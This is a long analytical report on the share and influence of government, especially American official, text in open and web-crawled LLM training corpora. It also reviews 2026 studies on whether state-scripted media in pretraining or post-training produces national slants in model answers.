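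Non-government text in Common Corpus could produce an American tilt on its own. The corpus's American newspapers, digitised by the Library of Congress and dating from 1690 to 1963, contain about 199 billion tokens, more than four times as many as its American government text excluding patents. These newspapers covered the Spanish-American War, both world wars and the Korean War for American readers, and they probably contain more about foreign countries than court decisions do.

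The government documents in two national projects come mostly from each project's own government. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus of 155 billion tokens of openly licensed German text from 41 sources. Political and legal documents, all German or from the EU, make up 4.3% of the corpus, and historical newspapers make up 47%.

Much of the German political text is old. The minutes of the Reichstag, the parliament that sat until 1942, account for 0.7 billion tokens, more than twice as many as the debates of today's Bundestag. Reichstag speakers discussed war before the UN Charter prohibited the use of force. A count of government text by country would not show the text's age, although a document's date may matter as much as its author for questions of international law.

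The Dutch project has a much larger official component. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) describes the public part of the training data for GPT-NL, a model the Dutch economics ministry is funding. About 23 billion of the corpus's 36 billion Dutch tokens (64%) are Dutch official text, including 14 billion from municipal council documents. The corpus also has 207 billion English tokens, mainly from public-domain books, old newspapers and scientific papers. A little over a billion of these come from the EU, and almost none come from the American government.

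Builders of these corpora tend to collect text from governments they know and whose archives they can reach. A team in Paris gathered French and EU law, a German team gathered Bundestag text, and a Dutch team worked directly with Dutch agencies. The Common Pile only partly fits this pattern, since its lead authors work in Toronto but their only identifiable Canadian official source is the small parliamentary dataset. Still, American text leads in some open corpora at least partly because their builders relied on American archives. These teams review no comparable large corpus from China, Russia or India, so open corpora contain plenty of text from US allies but little from US rivals.

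### Stricter licences, more government text

Comparing corpora with different licence rules gives some evidence that government text takes up more of a corpus because it's easier to reuse. The most important rule concerns share-alike licences, such as Wikipedia's, which require anyone who adapts a text to release the result on the same terms. A company that wants to sell a model may worry that the model counts as an adaptation and that it would therefore have to leave Wikipedia out of its training data.

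| Corpus | Accepts share-alike text | Government share of collected text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL3M | No | nearly all |
| GPT-NL, Dutch part | No | 64% |
| Common Corpus | Yes | 20% |
| Common Pile | Yes | 16% |
| German Commons | Yes | 4% |

KL3M, the most extreme case, holds over 132 million documents. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, include a document if it was never under copyright, has entered the public domain, or has a licence with few enough conditions. They exclude all share-alike text. Of the fifteen sources in their legal assessment, thirteen are American, and the other two are the EU's Official Journal and British legislation. Kandpal and colleagues attribute KL3M's heavy reliance on government documents to its exclusion of share-alike text.

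Strict licence rules can't fully explain why some of these corpora contain so much government text. KL3M began as a dataset for legal work, so it would have been full of statutes and court filings under any licence rule. Dutch has less free text than English, which raises the share of government text in the Dutch corpus. The English part of the same corpus follows the same strict rule but contains very little government text, because its builders filled it with old books and papers. A strict rule seems to lead builders to choose text whose legal status is simple, which in practice means government documents or very old publications.

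The KL3M rules wouldn't exclude every rival government. Bommarito and colleagues accept a licence that requires credit when they can credit one large publisher, such as the EU. The Kremlin's website would seem to qualify on the same grounds. Bommarito and colleagues assessed hundreds of sources, and the first set they chose is overwhelmingly American.

KL3M may still be the open corpus with the most American diplomatic language. It has a dedicated collection of federal websites, and the project also offers a database of more than 3.2 million of them. Such sites carry State Department statements and White House briefings. The Common Pile has no equivalent source and relies on GovInfo, where such statements are less common. KL3M is probably the best place to start looking for an effect of American government framing, even though few developers would choose it for a general assistant.

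Developers who want a capable model have an incentive to keep official text to a small part of the training mixture, whatever its licence. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on seven corpora and tested them on general knowledge and common sense. The model trained on KL3M came last, with an average score of 36.2, compared with 40.8 for the Common Pile's mixture and 43.7 for FineWeb, a filtered web corpus without licence restrictions.

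Almost all the news in the Open License Corpus of 2023 came from Voice of America, but the corpus is now mainly of historical interest. It contained about 0.85 terabytes of text from 12 sources, a ninth of the Common Pile's size, and a model trained on it averaged 37.3 on the same tests. Later corpora include more news sites and many more sources of other kinds, so the 2023 proportions are a poor guide to the corpora that developers can download today.

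### Models trained on these corpora

Only a few models are known to have been trained mainly on these collections, and they are small. Kandpal and colleagues trained two versions of Comma, each with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which perform about as well as models of the same size from 2023 and 2024. Pleias trained models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters on Common Corpus. The smaller one used a filtered selection of about 1 trillion tokens. Langlais and colleagues don't break that selection down by source in their description of the training, so the share of government text in it is unknown. GPT-NL was trained on the public Dutch corpus and about 25 billion more Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners.

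None of these models is known to run a widely used chatbot, and there seem to be no reliable figures on how many people use them. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus is large enough to train only small models. By comparison, the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

Large developers can add an open corpus to a much bigger collection without announcing it, which would heavily dilute the official text. If a developer put Comma's entire trillion-token mixture into a training run of 36 trillion tokens, the five official sources would supply about 0.2% of the total, and half of that would be patents. The official text could have a larger effect on a narrow subject, particularly if the rest of the collection contained little about it.

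The open corpora are also a poor guide to what a web crawl contains, so the shares of government text measured here can't stand in for those in the web collections behind most large models. When Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the thousand largest domains in FineWeb, less than 2% of the pages and 1% of the domain names overlapped. They had concentrated on large sets of PDF files, whereas ordinary crawls mostly collect web pages. A parliamentary report that fills hundreds of pages in an open corpus may appear in a web corpus only as a press release or a news story about it.

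## Government text in corpora taken from the web

Most large models learn mainly from web pages, where American government text has a much smaller share than in the Common Pile. Web corpora usually start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes its page counts by top-level domain (the last part of a site's name). The United States reserves two of these domains, .gov for its federal, state and local governments and .mil for its armed forces.

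| Year | .gov and .mil | All of .ru | All of .uk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 1.69% | 0.11% | 1.74% |
| 2018 | 0.28% | 6.06% | 2.22% |
| 2021 | 0.41% | 4.79% | 2.38% |
| 2023 | 0.47% | 4.27% | 0.77% |
| 2025 | 0.43% | 4.28% | 2.18% |
| 2026 (early) | 0.44% | 4.56% | 2.02% |

In 2014, Common Crawl had about fifteen times as many pages from official US domains as from all of .ru. By 2018, it had more than twenty times as many pages from .ru as from the official US domains. Neither country's output can have changed that much in four years, so most of the change must come from how Common Crawl chose its pages. A corpus that pools old and new crawls, as FineWeb does, includes some of the earlier, more American selection.

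### From pages to tokens

Pages differ in length, so a share of pages is only a rough guide to a share of tokens. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives token counts for C4, which Google researchers built from a single web crawl in April 2019. The .gov domain was among the 25 with the most text. The US military's domain, .mil, supplied 33.9 million tokens and the British defence ministry's, .mod.uk, 1.2 million. The American total is 28 times the British one, while the US armed forces are about nine times the size of Britain's. The .mil domain still made up only 0.02% of C4's 156 billion tokens. Its pages averaged 580 tokens, compared with 427 for the whole corpus.

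Much of C4's bias toward American text comes from non-government pages. Dodge and colleagues estimated that servers in the United States hosted 51% of C4's pages. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the US did. Server location is a poor proxy for an author's country, since many foreign sites rent American servers, but the gap is very wide.

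Nobody seems to have published .gov's share of tokens in FineWeb, or in Dolma, the corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models, although anyone can download both and count. English usually accounts for nearly half of a month's crawl, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and almost all .gov pages are in English. As a rough estimate, dropping the other languages should therefore double the American official share, to about 1% of pages. If these pages are longer than average, as .mil pages were in C4, their share of tokens would be slightly higher. In a corpus of 15 trillion English tokens, 1% is 150 billion, nearly twice the official text in the Common Pile's training mixture.

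### Other governments' pages

Common Crawl also lists the domains with the most pages in its December 2025 crawl. These are some of the official ones.

| Domain | Publisher | Pages (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| europa.eu | European Union | 1,320 |
| nih.gov | US National Institutes of Health | 637 |
| nasa.gov | US space agency | 532 |
| af.mil | US Air Force | 487 |
| nsw.gov.au | New South Wales | 419 |
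| ca.gov | California | 297 |
| un.org | United Nations | 214 |
| gov.ru | Russian ministries and agencies | 174 |
| kremlin.ru | Russian presidency | 158 |
| canada.ca | Canadian federal government | 137 |
| bundestag.de | German parliament | 104 |
| senate.gov | US Senate | 88 |

At the 2025 average share, .gov and .mil would have about 9 million pages in this crawl, against a third of a million for the two Russian domains. But six American agencies for health, space, weather, farming, geology and measurement supply 2.4 million of the 9 million, and nine state governments supply another 1.2 million. The State Department's site is not among the domains with more than 78,000 pages, so the Kremlin's site has at least twice as many. The American lead in texts in which governments justify wars may therefore be much smaller than the lead in total pages, or absent. The main reason to doubt this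 is that the US Air Force has more pages than both Russian domains together, and presumably many of them describe military operations.

The list has no total for Britain, China or India, because it counts each department under gov.uk, gov.cn or gov.in as a separate domain, and none of these reaches 78,000 pages. In its March 2025 crawl, Common Crawl counted 12.0 million pages under .gov and 10.3 million under the whole of Iran's .ir domain. Most .ir pages belong to businesses, newspapers and private citizens, so American official pages must outnumber Iranian ones by a wide margin.

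Counting by suffix also favours the United States, because most of its agencies use .gov. The Canadian government uses canada.ca and the Swiss government admin.ch, which a search for "gov" would miss. In one dataset discussed in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025), only 67% of government sites used a dedicated government domain. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a corpus built partly by selecting official pages from existing web collections, and lists address patterns for many countries. Two of its authors checked each domain by hand, partly because some spam sites imitate .gov addresses. They still treat every .gov site as a federal work, although some belong to states such as California and Texas.

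A proper count of government pages would cost little. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, hosts an index of the 2.19 billion pages in the April 2026 crawl. Anyone can search it by web address, and a full pass takes a few minutes and costs a few cents. Most of the work would be compiling a fair list of official domains.

### What the crawler collects

Common Crawl takes only a sample of large sites. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that lists what a site's owner wants crawlers to skip, and it limits its requests to avoid overloading servers. Common Crawl warns that high-ranking domains tend to be underrepresented as a result. Internet Archive's *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive* (2025) reported that more than 100 million unique US government pages had been saved, with a third of the work still to do. Common Crawl's March 2025 crawl had about an eighth as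 many. A single crawl may well underrepresent the US government relative to what it publishes online. There is no similar figure for other governments, so it is unclear whether they are underrepresented more or less.

Common Crawl also truncates large files. The limit was one mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and is now five. An ordinary web page fits easily, but a long inquiry report in PDF may not. The crawl therefore tends to keep the press release and lose part of the report, including the legal reasoning or dissenting views that the press release leaves out.

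A configuration error, rather than a licence or editorial judgement, once changed the balance between British official and commercial text in Common Crawl. Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded* explains that affected crawls from September 2022 to October 2023 skipped every site under co.uk, org.uk, com.au, com.br, co.il, com.ua and some other suffixes, none of them governmental. The .uk share of pages fell from 2.38% in 2021 to 0.77% in 2023, then rose to 2.09% in 2024. If the number of official British pages stayed about the same, their share of British pages nearly tripled between 2021 and 2023.

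The removal of American federal pages in 2025 had no visible effect of this kind. Agencies took down thousands of pages after the change of administration, and the foreign aid agency's whole site went offline in February, but .gov and .mil supplied 0.44% of pages in 2024, 0.43% in 2025 and 0.44% in early 2026. The removed pages were few among 12 million, and earlier crawls still contain many of them. Common Crawl was also one of six institutions that saved federal sites between September 2024 and April 2025, and the End of Term Web Archive's *End of Term 2024 Dataset* offers the results for download. The removals could matter on a narrow subject, such as American aid to a particular country, but nobody seems to have measured that.

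### What the filters keep

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects. C4 contains 156 billion tokens, filtered from 1.4 trillion tokens of English. Its filters removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector gave less than a 99% chance of being English. Most official prose probably passes the first two filters. The third, like the Common Pile's language filter, leaves only the English versions of Russian and Chinese official sites. These versions consist mostly of text the governments chose to translate for foreign readers, whereas American official text written for Americans passes in full.

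Another C4 rule removed any page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% of a sample of the removed pages fell into largely sexual clusters. Some other clusters consisted of legal and political documents. The list includes "rape", so the rule would have removed a court judgment or UN report on sexual violence in war, whichever government was responsible.

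More recent filters try to identify useful text directly. To make FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a language model score half a million snippets of FineWeb from 0 to 5 for educational quality, trained a smaller model to imitate the scores, and kept text scoring at least 3. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, applied the smaller model to samples from each FineWeb release and found that 9.7% of tokens since 2022 met the threshold. NASA's explanations of orbits would probably pass such a filter, but it is less clear that a State Department briefing would. The filter may therefore raise the share of government text while making that text more scientific and less diplomatic. Comparing the web addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu would test this guess.

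Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can lower the count for official domains while leaving much of the official wording in place. When several sites reprint a government statement in full, only one copy may survive, and it may not be the one on the government's own site. Passages quoted inside longer articles usually survive because the articles around them differ.

Filtering out AI-written text could soon raise the share of government text in web corpora. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that AI wrote or edited the text on 29.5% of recent .com pages in Common Crawl. After adjustment for language, length and how well connected the sites are, the estimates are 26.4% for .com and 7.5% for .gov. If a developer removed all such pages, .gov would gain about a quarter relative to .com. The .gov estimate is uncertain because the crawl contains few .gov pages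 for many of the page types used in the adjustment.

### News sites that block AI crawlers

Newspapers have been withdrawing from training data since 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler would obey robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets and compared them with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy and political leaning. They found that 34.2% of the outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler. The figure was 55.4% among outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% among those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports the same pattern in a different set of sites, where 10 of the 14 most popular misinformation sites placed no limits on AI crawlers.

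In FineWeb, the share of tokens from outlets with the high rating fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. If American official pages make up about 1% of an English web corpus, they now supply several times as much text as these outlets do.

There is no published figure for the share of government sites that block crawlers. Many must allow crawling, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and still collects millions of their pages. Government sites' overall share of pages has stayed between 0.43% and 0.47% since 2023. It has not risen as newspapers have withdrawn, as one would expect given how little of the web those newspapers supply.

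Blocking should have a larger effect on subjects that newspapers cover heavily. Suppose official sites supply 10% of the text about a war and newspapers that later block crawlers supply 40%. If those newspapers lose two fifths of their text, the official share rises to about 12%. The shares of partisan and unreliable sites rise by the same proportion, and some of those sites are hostile to Washington. So blocking strengthens the argument that official text is overweighted on wars, but it doesn't clearly favour the American version of events.

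Blocking is also partly reversible. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports that some popular sites lifted their restrictions, probably after signing licensing deals with AI companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others. A company with such deals can recover much of the lost reporting, mostly from American and European newspapers, while developers who depend on Common Crawl cannot. The amount of news text involved may be modest. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), which tested the effect of honouring these restrictions, ten leading news domains, including the BBC and the *New York Times*, accounted for only about a billion of the lost tokens, compared with ten billion from nine medical domains.

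### Official text on unofficial sites

Domain counts miss official text that other sites republish, and patents are the clearest case. The site with the most tokens in C4 was patents.google.com, and patents.com was in the top ten. A count by suffix would class both as commercial. More than a tenth of the patents on Google's site came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google had machine-translated many of them. Reuse law may affect even a corpus whose makers ignored licences. Anyone may republish text that is free to copy, and each new copy makes a crawler more likely to find it.

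The December 2025 crawl includes 112,513 pages from WikiLeaks, more than from the State Department's own site. WikiLeaks hosts a quarter of a million leaked American diplomatic cables, which are often franker than official statements. Many of the WikiLeaks pages in the crawl may be leaked government text. The crawl also includes 318,266 pages from Wikisource, a volunteer library.

State-owned news sites also carry official statements at length. Voice of America has 247,673 pages in the same crawl, compared with 130,304 for *China Daily* and 101,294 for Russia's RIA Novosti. Voice of America's lead is much smaller than that of American official domains over Russian ones.

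Official wording can gain further weight in training when it appears in Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplies 0.2% of pages in the December 2025 crawl, but developers often add it again as a separate source. It made up 3% of the training mixture for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. If an editor quotes a sentence from a Pentagon briefing in an article on an air strike, that sentence could therefore count for more in training than the briefing itself.

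No study seems to have measured how far American official language spreads in this way. The closest evidence is from Waight and colleagues, who found that most copies of Chinese scripted news were outside known government and news domains. American statements may spread differently, since no ministry orders newspapers to print them, but the Chinese result is a good reason to treat the 1% estimate as a minimum for official wording.

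### What developers disclose

Developers of the leading models could settle much of this by publishing a list of domains with token counts. The EU's AI Act seems to come close to requiring one. Under Article 53(1)(d), providers of general-purpose models in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, following the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the trade news site PYMNTS, providers using the template list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, or the top 5% if they are smaller firms.

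The duty began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when it began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. By the time enforcement began, there were 39. The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which crawls, which matters because the share of official pages has varied sixfold between years.

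By early December, the group had found 80 summaries and judged that 46 more models needed one, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The group gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. DeepSeek-V4, one of the few Chinese models with a summary, got a D+ for both.

Even full compliance would leave gaps. The template has separate sections for public datasets and scraped websites, so a developer who downloads Common Crawl can apparently name it as a dataset and list no domains. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the required detail varies by source to protect trade secrets. Where developers must list domains, they need to give only names, not amounts. The list could also be very long. *Organize the Web* (2025) counted about 14.7 million domains in a sample of 200 billion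 tokens, and a tenth of that is nearly 1.5 million names. Such a list could show that the State Department and the Kremlin were both present, but not how much text came from each.

The summaries for models trained on public data come closest to an answer. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers a small model trained only on public datasets, so an outsider can download the datasets and count the official pages. For the models behind the most popular chatbots, the Commission would have to demand the figures. In August 2026 it sent leading developers its first requests for information under the Act, some of them about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

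## Experiments on where in training a national slant arises

Two studies from May 2026 reach seemingly opposite conclusions about whether official pages in training data influence what a model writes, which counting those pages cannot show. Waight and colleagues conclude that state control of the media already shapes models' answers through the training data. Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University argue in *It's the humans, not the data* that geopolitical bias starts in post-training. Both studies are mainly about China, and neither involved training a model on American official text.

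### Scripted news in the training data

In the first of their six studies, Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens taken from Common Crawl. They compared it with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A web document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the cut-off and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

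The overall match rate of 1.64% is about 3.1 million of 189 million Chinese documents. Documents that named political leaders and institutions matched more often, while those about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Matching documents outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because deduplication can remove a Wikipedia page when another site has copied it. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text instead of its web address, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

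Known government and news domains supplied only 12% of the matches, though this exceeds their 7.64% share of all the Chinese documents. The site with the most matches, which belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, had only 4,059 of the 3.1 million. The top ten also included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Most matches were pages in which some passages used the state's standard wording, often next to unrelated material, rather than full reprints. So the 1.64% measures how far official phrasing has spread, and much of it may come from people who were not following a script.

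The supplementary analysis also found that government text in the strict sense, meaning pages from gov.cn (the Chinese government's domain) and chinacourt.org (a court website), made up 1.65% of the Chinese documents. The rough estimate for American official pages in an English web corpus is about 1%. The Chinese government may therefore have a larger share of Chinese web text than the American government has of English web text, although English makes up far more of most corpora.

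The second study was the memorisation test on commercial models. Waight and colleagues also tried phrases typical of other Chinese web text, and the models completed these no more often than the state-coordinated ones. Predictable slogans are an unlikely explanation, because the state phrases were harder to guess. Only about 6% of them had a single ending anywhere in CulturaX, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases.

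The higher rates for newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, may partly reflect changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the team gave the newer models a different prompt and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, but kept the older models' original answers.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training. Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13B, a Meta base model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

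- news that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
- random web pages from CulturaX, after removing those that resembled state-coordinated media

Every copy then went through the same short post-training on 6,706 examples, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. The comparison model had this post-training but no extra Chinese text. GPT-4o read pairs of answers to 144 questions about China and chose the answer more favourable to the country. If the extra text had no effect, each model's answer would be chosen about half the time.

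Training on 6,400 scripted documents produced the win rate of almost 80% mentioned earlier. The other state news had a smaller effect, and random web text had the smallest. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 web documents both answered yes. The model trained on the same number of scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

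Random Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, so scripts probably don't explain all of the 80%. The difference between scripted and other state news is better evidence of the scripts' effect, because the team matched the two sets. It suggests that the government's own wording has an effect beyond that of ordinary coverage in controlled newspapers.

The effect was weaker in other languages. Among these, it was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training documents, and smaller in Korean. English answers also became more favourable, but by less. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

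The 6,400 added training examples had at most 512 tokens each, or no more than 3.3 million in total, while Meta had trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion. Such a small addition probably had a large effect because it came last. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, the researchers' account for general readers, cautions that recently added documents are more likely to influence a model. In ordinary pretraining, scripted articles would be scattered among billions of other documents.

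The team also used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The experiment resembles a light round of post-training about as much as pretraining in its size and timing. It shows that state-scripted text can shift a model's answers, but not how large the shift is in a commercial model.

When Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the scripted news had less effect on answers in Chinese. This result, reported in the supplement, bears directly on the disagreement with Bladon and Bent. The translated examples were fewer than seven thousand general instructions with no political aim. Companies use far more post-training data, often in several languages, so they may weaken a slant from pretraining without trying to.

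### The same questions in different languages

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude, so the other three studies looked for indirect evidence in finished models. If state media shapes the Chinese text in the training data, a model's answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which was which. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% for other questions.

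With another model as the judge, the figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

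The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, such as Vietnam, Turkey and Finland. Where the press was less free, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language. Answers about the United States in the same languages generally showed no such pattern, so the models were not simply more positive about everything in those languages.

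This is still a correlation. Governments that control the press also censor their critics, and an audit of finished models can't separate the effect of official text from that of missing criticism. Waight and colleagues count both as state influence, which is reasonable for their argument. But the claim about American publications concerns only the amount of official text, because the US government has no comparable control over what American newspapers print.

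*Cross-National Audit* repeats the 37-country test with the newest models when the paper came out, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The pattern held, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability across these models. The repeat leaves out any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original study kept refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the remaining questions differ from model to model. *Model Audit* also leaves out refused questions in the Chinese–English comparison and explains that refusals usually lost to real answers when they were kept.

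If a model favours a government equally in every language, comparing its answers across languages won't reveal the slant. *Cross-Model Audit* gives DeepSeek V4 Pro as an example and instead compares different models' answers in the same language. In an earlier comparison of this kind, Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions. GPT-4o was more favourable to the United States, Britain and Germany. This comparison is the closest the project comes to measuring an American slant, but it can't show which model was further from a fair answer.

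The paper acknowledges two main limits. Its methods could identify only some of the text that the Chinese state influences, and none of its experiments shows what a commercial model would have written without it. The paper also warns that companies could remove the gap between languages without removing the influence, for example by translating every question internally.

### Seven models before and after post-training

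Bladon and Bent compared seven base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with the post-trained versions that the same companies had released. In each test, they described a clash between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after it crosses the border, and asked the model to answer A or B for which country acted more justifiably. They also asked which country acted less justifiably, and repeated the test with the countries in the opposite order.

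The 28 country pairs are drawn from eight countries: China, the United States, France, Japan, Australia, Canada, Indonesia and Venezuela. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios in English and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. Their main analysis uses the 31 scenarios in which asking which country was more justified and asking which was less justified gave opposite preferences at least 70% of the time. A model that picks China for both questions is probably reacting to the wording or to the position of the answer. A looser filter that kept 75 scenarios did not change the direction of the results.

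The results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. If a model gives China a probability of 73% and the other country 27%, the ratio is about 2.7 to 1 and the log-odds are about +1. Zero means no preference, and a negative number means the model favours the other country. The scores below are averages for English prompts, and the approximate ones are calculated from other figures in the paper.

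| Model | Maker | Base model | After post-training | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba, China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu, China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan, China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI, China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 | Meta, US | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 | Google, US | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
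| Mistral 7B | Mistral, France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

Qwen shifted by far the most. Its base model gave China a probability of about 46%, and its post-trained version about 95%. Both versions share the same pretraining, so the change must come from post-training. Six of the seven models, all except Yi, moved in what Bladon and Bent call the maker's direction, which means towards China for models from Chinese companies and away from it for models from Western ones.

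"The maker's direction" is a loose label, since a French model that turns against China counts as following its maker. In English, the post-trained Mistral disfavoured France, at −1.46. In French, it scored +0.45 for France, slightly below Google's Gemma at +0.57.

The American models, Llama and Gemma, are more relevant to the claim about US text. Both favoured Indonesia, Canada and Australia over China more strongly than they favoured the United States over China. All three Western models sided against China least strongly when its opponent was the United States. These results look like a slant against China and give little support to a specifically pro-American one.

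Bladon and Bent also tested invented countries. Qwen was most favourable to "Zhaodong" and least favourable to "Bretherland", which suggests that its preference depends partly on how a name sounds. There are no official documents about Zhaodong, so memorised accounts of particular wars can't fully explain the result. The model could still have learned from its training text to associate Chinese-sounding names with good things.

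Qwen's large score may also exaggerate the slant its users would notice. When Bladon and Bent let the model explain its reasoning before answering, it chose China about as often as the other country, because it tended to pick whichever country was option B. The underlying probabilities still favoured China, but less strongly, with log-odds of +0.84 instead of +2.91.

### How neutral the base models are

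Bladon and Bent call six of the seven base models near-neutral. They leave out GLM because its supposed base model may already have had some post-training. The six scores range from −0.73 to −0.15. The lowest is Mistral's, which is almost meaningless because its base model put only 0.04% of its probability on A or B. The other five models gave China a probability of between 38% and 46%.

These preferences are small, and Qwen's is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but all six scores are negative, including those of three Chinese models. If each score had an equal and independent chance of being positive or negative, all six would have the same sign about 3% of the time. The models aren't independent, because developers train on much of the same web text, but that shared text could also easily explain a shared slant. The results are consistent with pretraining producing a small anti-China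 slant that post-training then enlarges or reverses.

The Chinese prompts provide more evidence for a pretraining effect. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.32 log-odds on average. The differences ranged from 0.06 to 0.81, and all seven would be unlikely to go in the same direction by chance. After post-training, only five of the seven models showed this pattern. Bladon and Bent use the base results mainly for comparison, but these results are what Waight and colleagues' theory would predict. The translations could also explain the differences, because Claude wrote the Chinese scenarios in the style of Xinhua.

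Forced choice may also miss a base model's preferences. Apart from Mistral's, the base models put at least 99% of their probability on A or B, so they clearly followed the format, but a model could do this while ignoring the story. If it always chose A, reversing the countries would bring its score to zero and it would look neutral. The filter for consistent scenarios reduces this problem, but it pools base and post-trained models, so it doesn't prove that the base models understood the questions.

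Bladon and Bent say they can't tell whether post-training creates a bias or makes an existing one visible to their test. They think the Qwen result suggests that post-training creates it, because the test clearly detects a preference in the post-trained version. But the test may work better on models that have learned to answer questions, so the result doesn't rule out an existing bias.

The evidence for a link to the maker's nationality is weaker than the evidence for post-training effects in general. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction that matches their maker's nationality. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. But the six include Mistral and GLM, the two models with doubtful base scores. Without them, four of five models match,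 and the p-values rise to about 0.38 and 0.17.

Bladon and Bent tested only small models, several of them years old, and none of the large commercial systems, in which Waight and colleagues found the biggest differences between Chinese and English. Their scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where they expect the Chinese companies' preferences to be strongest. They don't know which part of post-training causes the shifts, or whether any company intended them. Tuning a model to be helpful or cautious might accidentally change its responses about other countries.

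### Evidence from domestic politics

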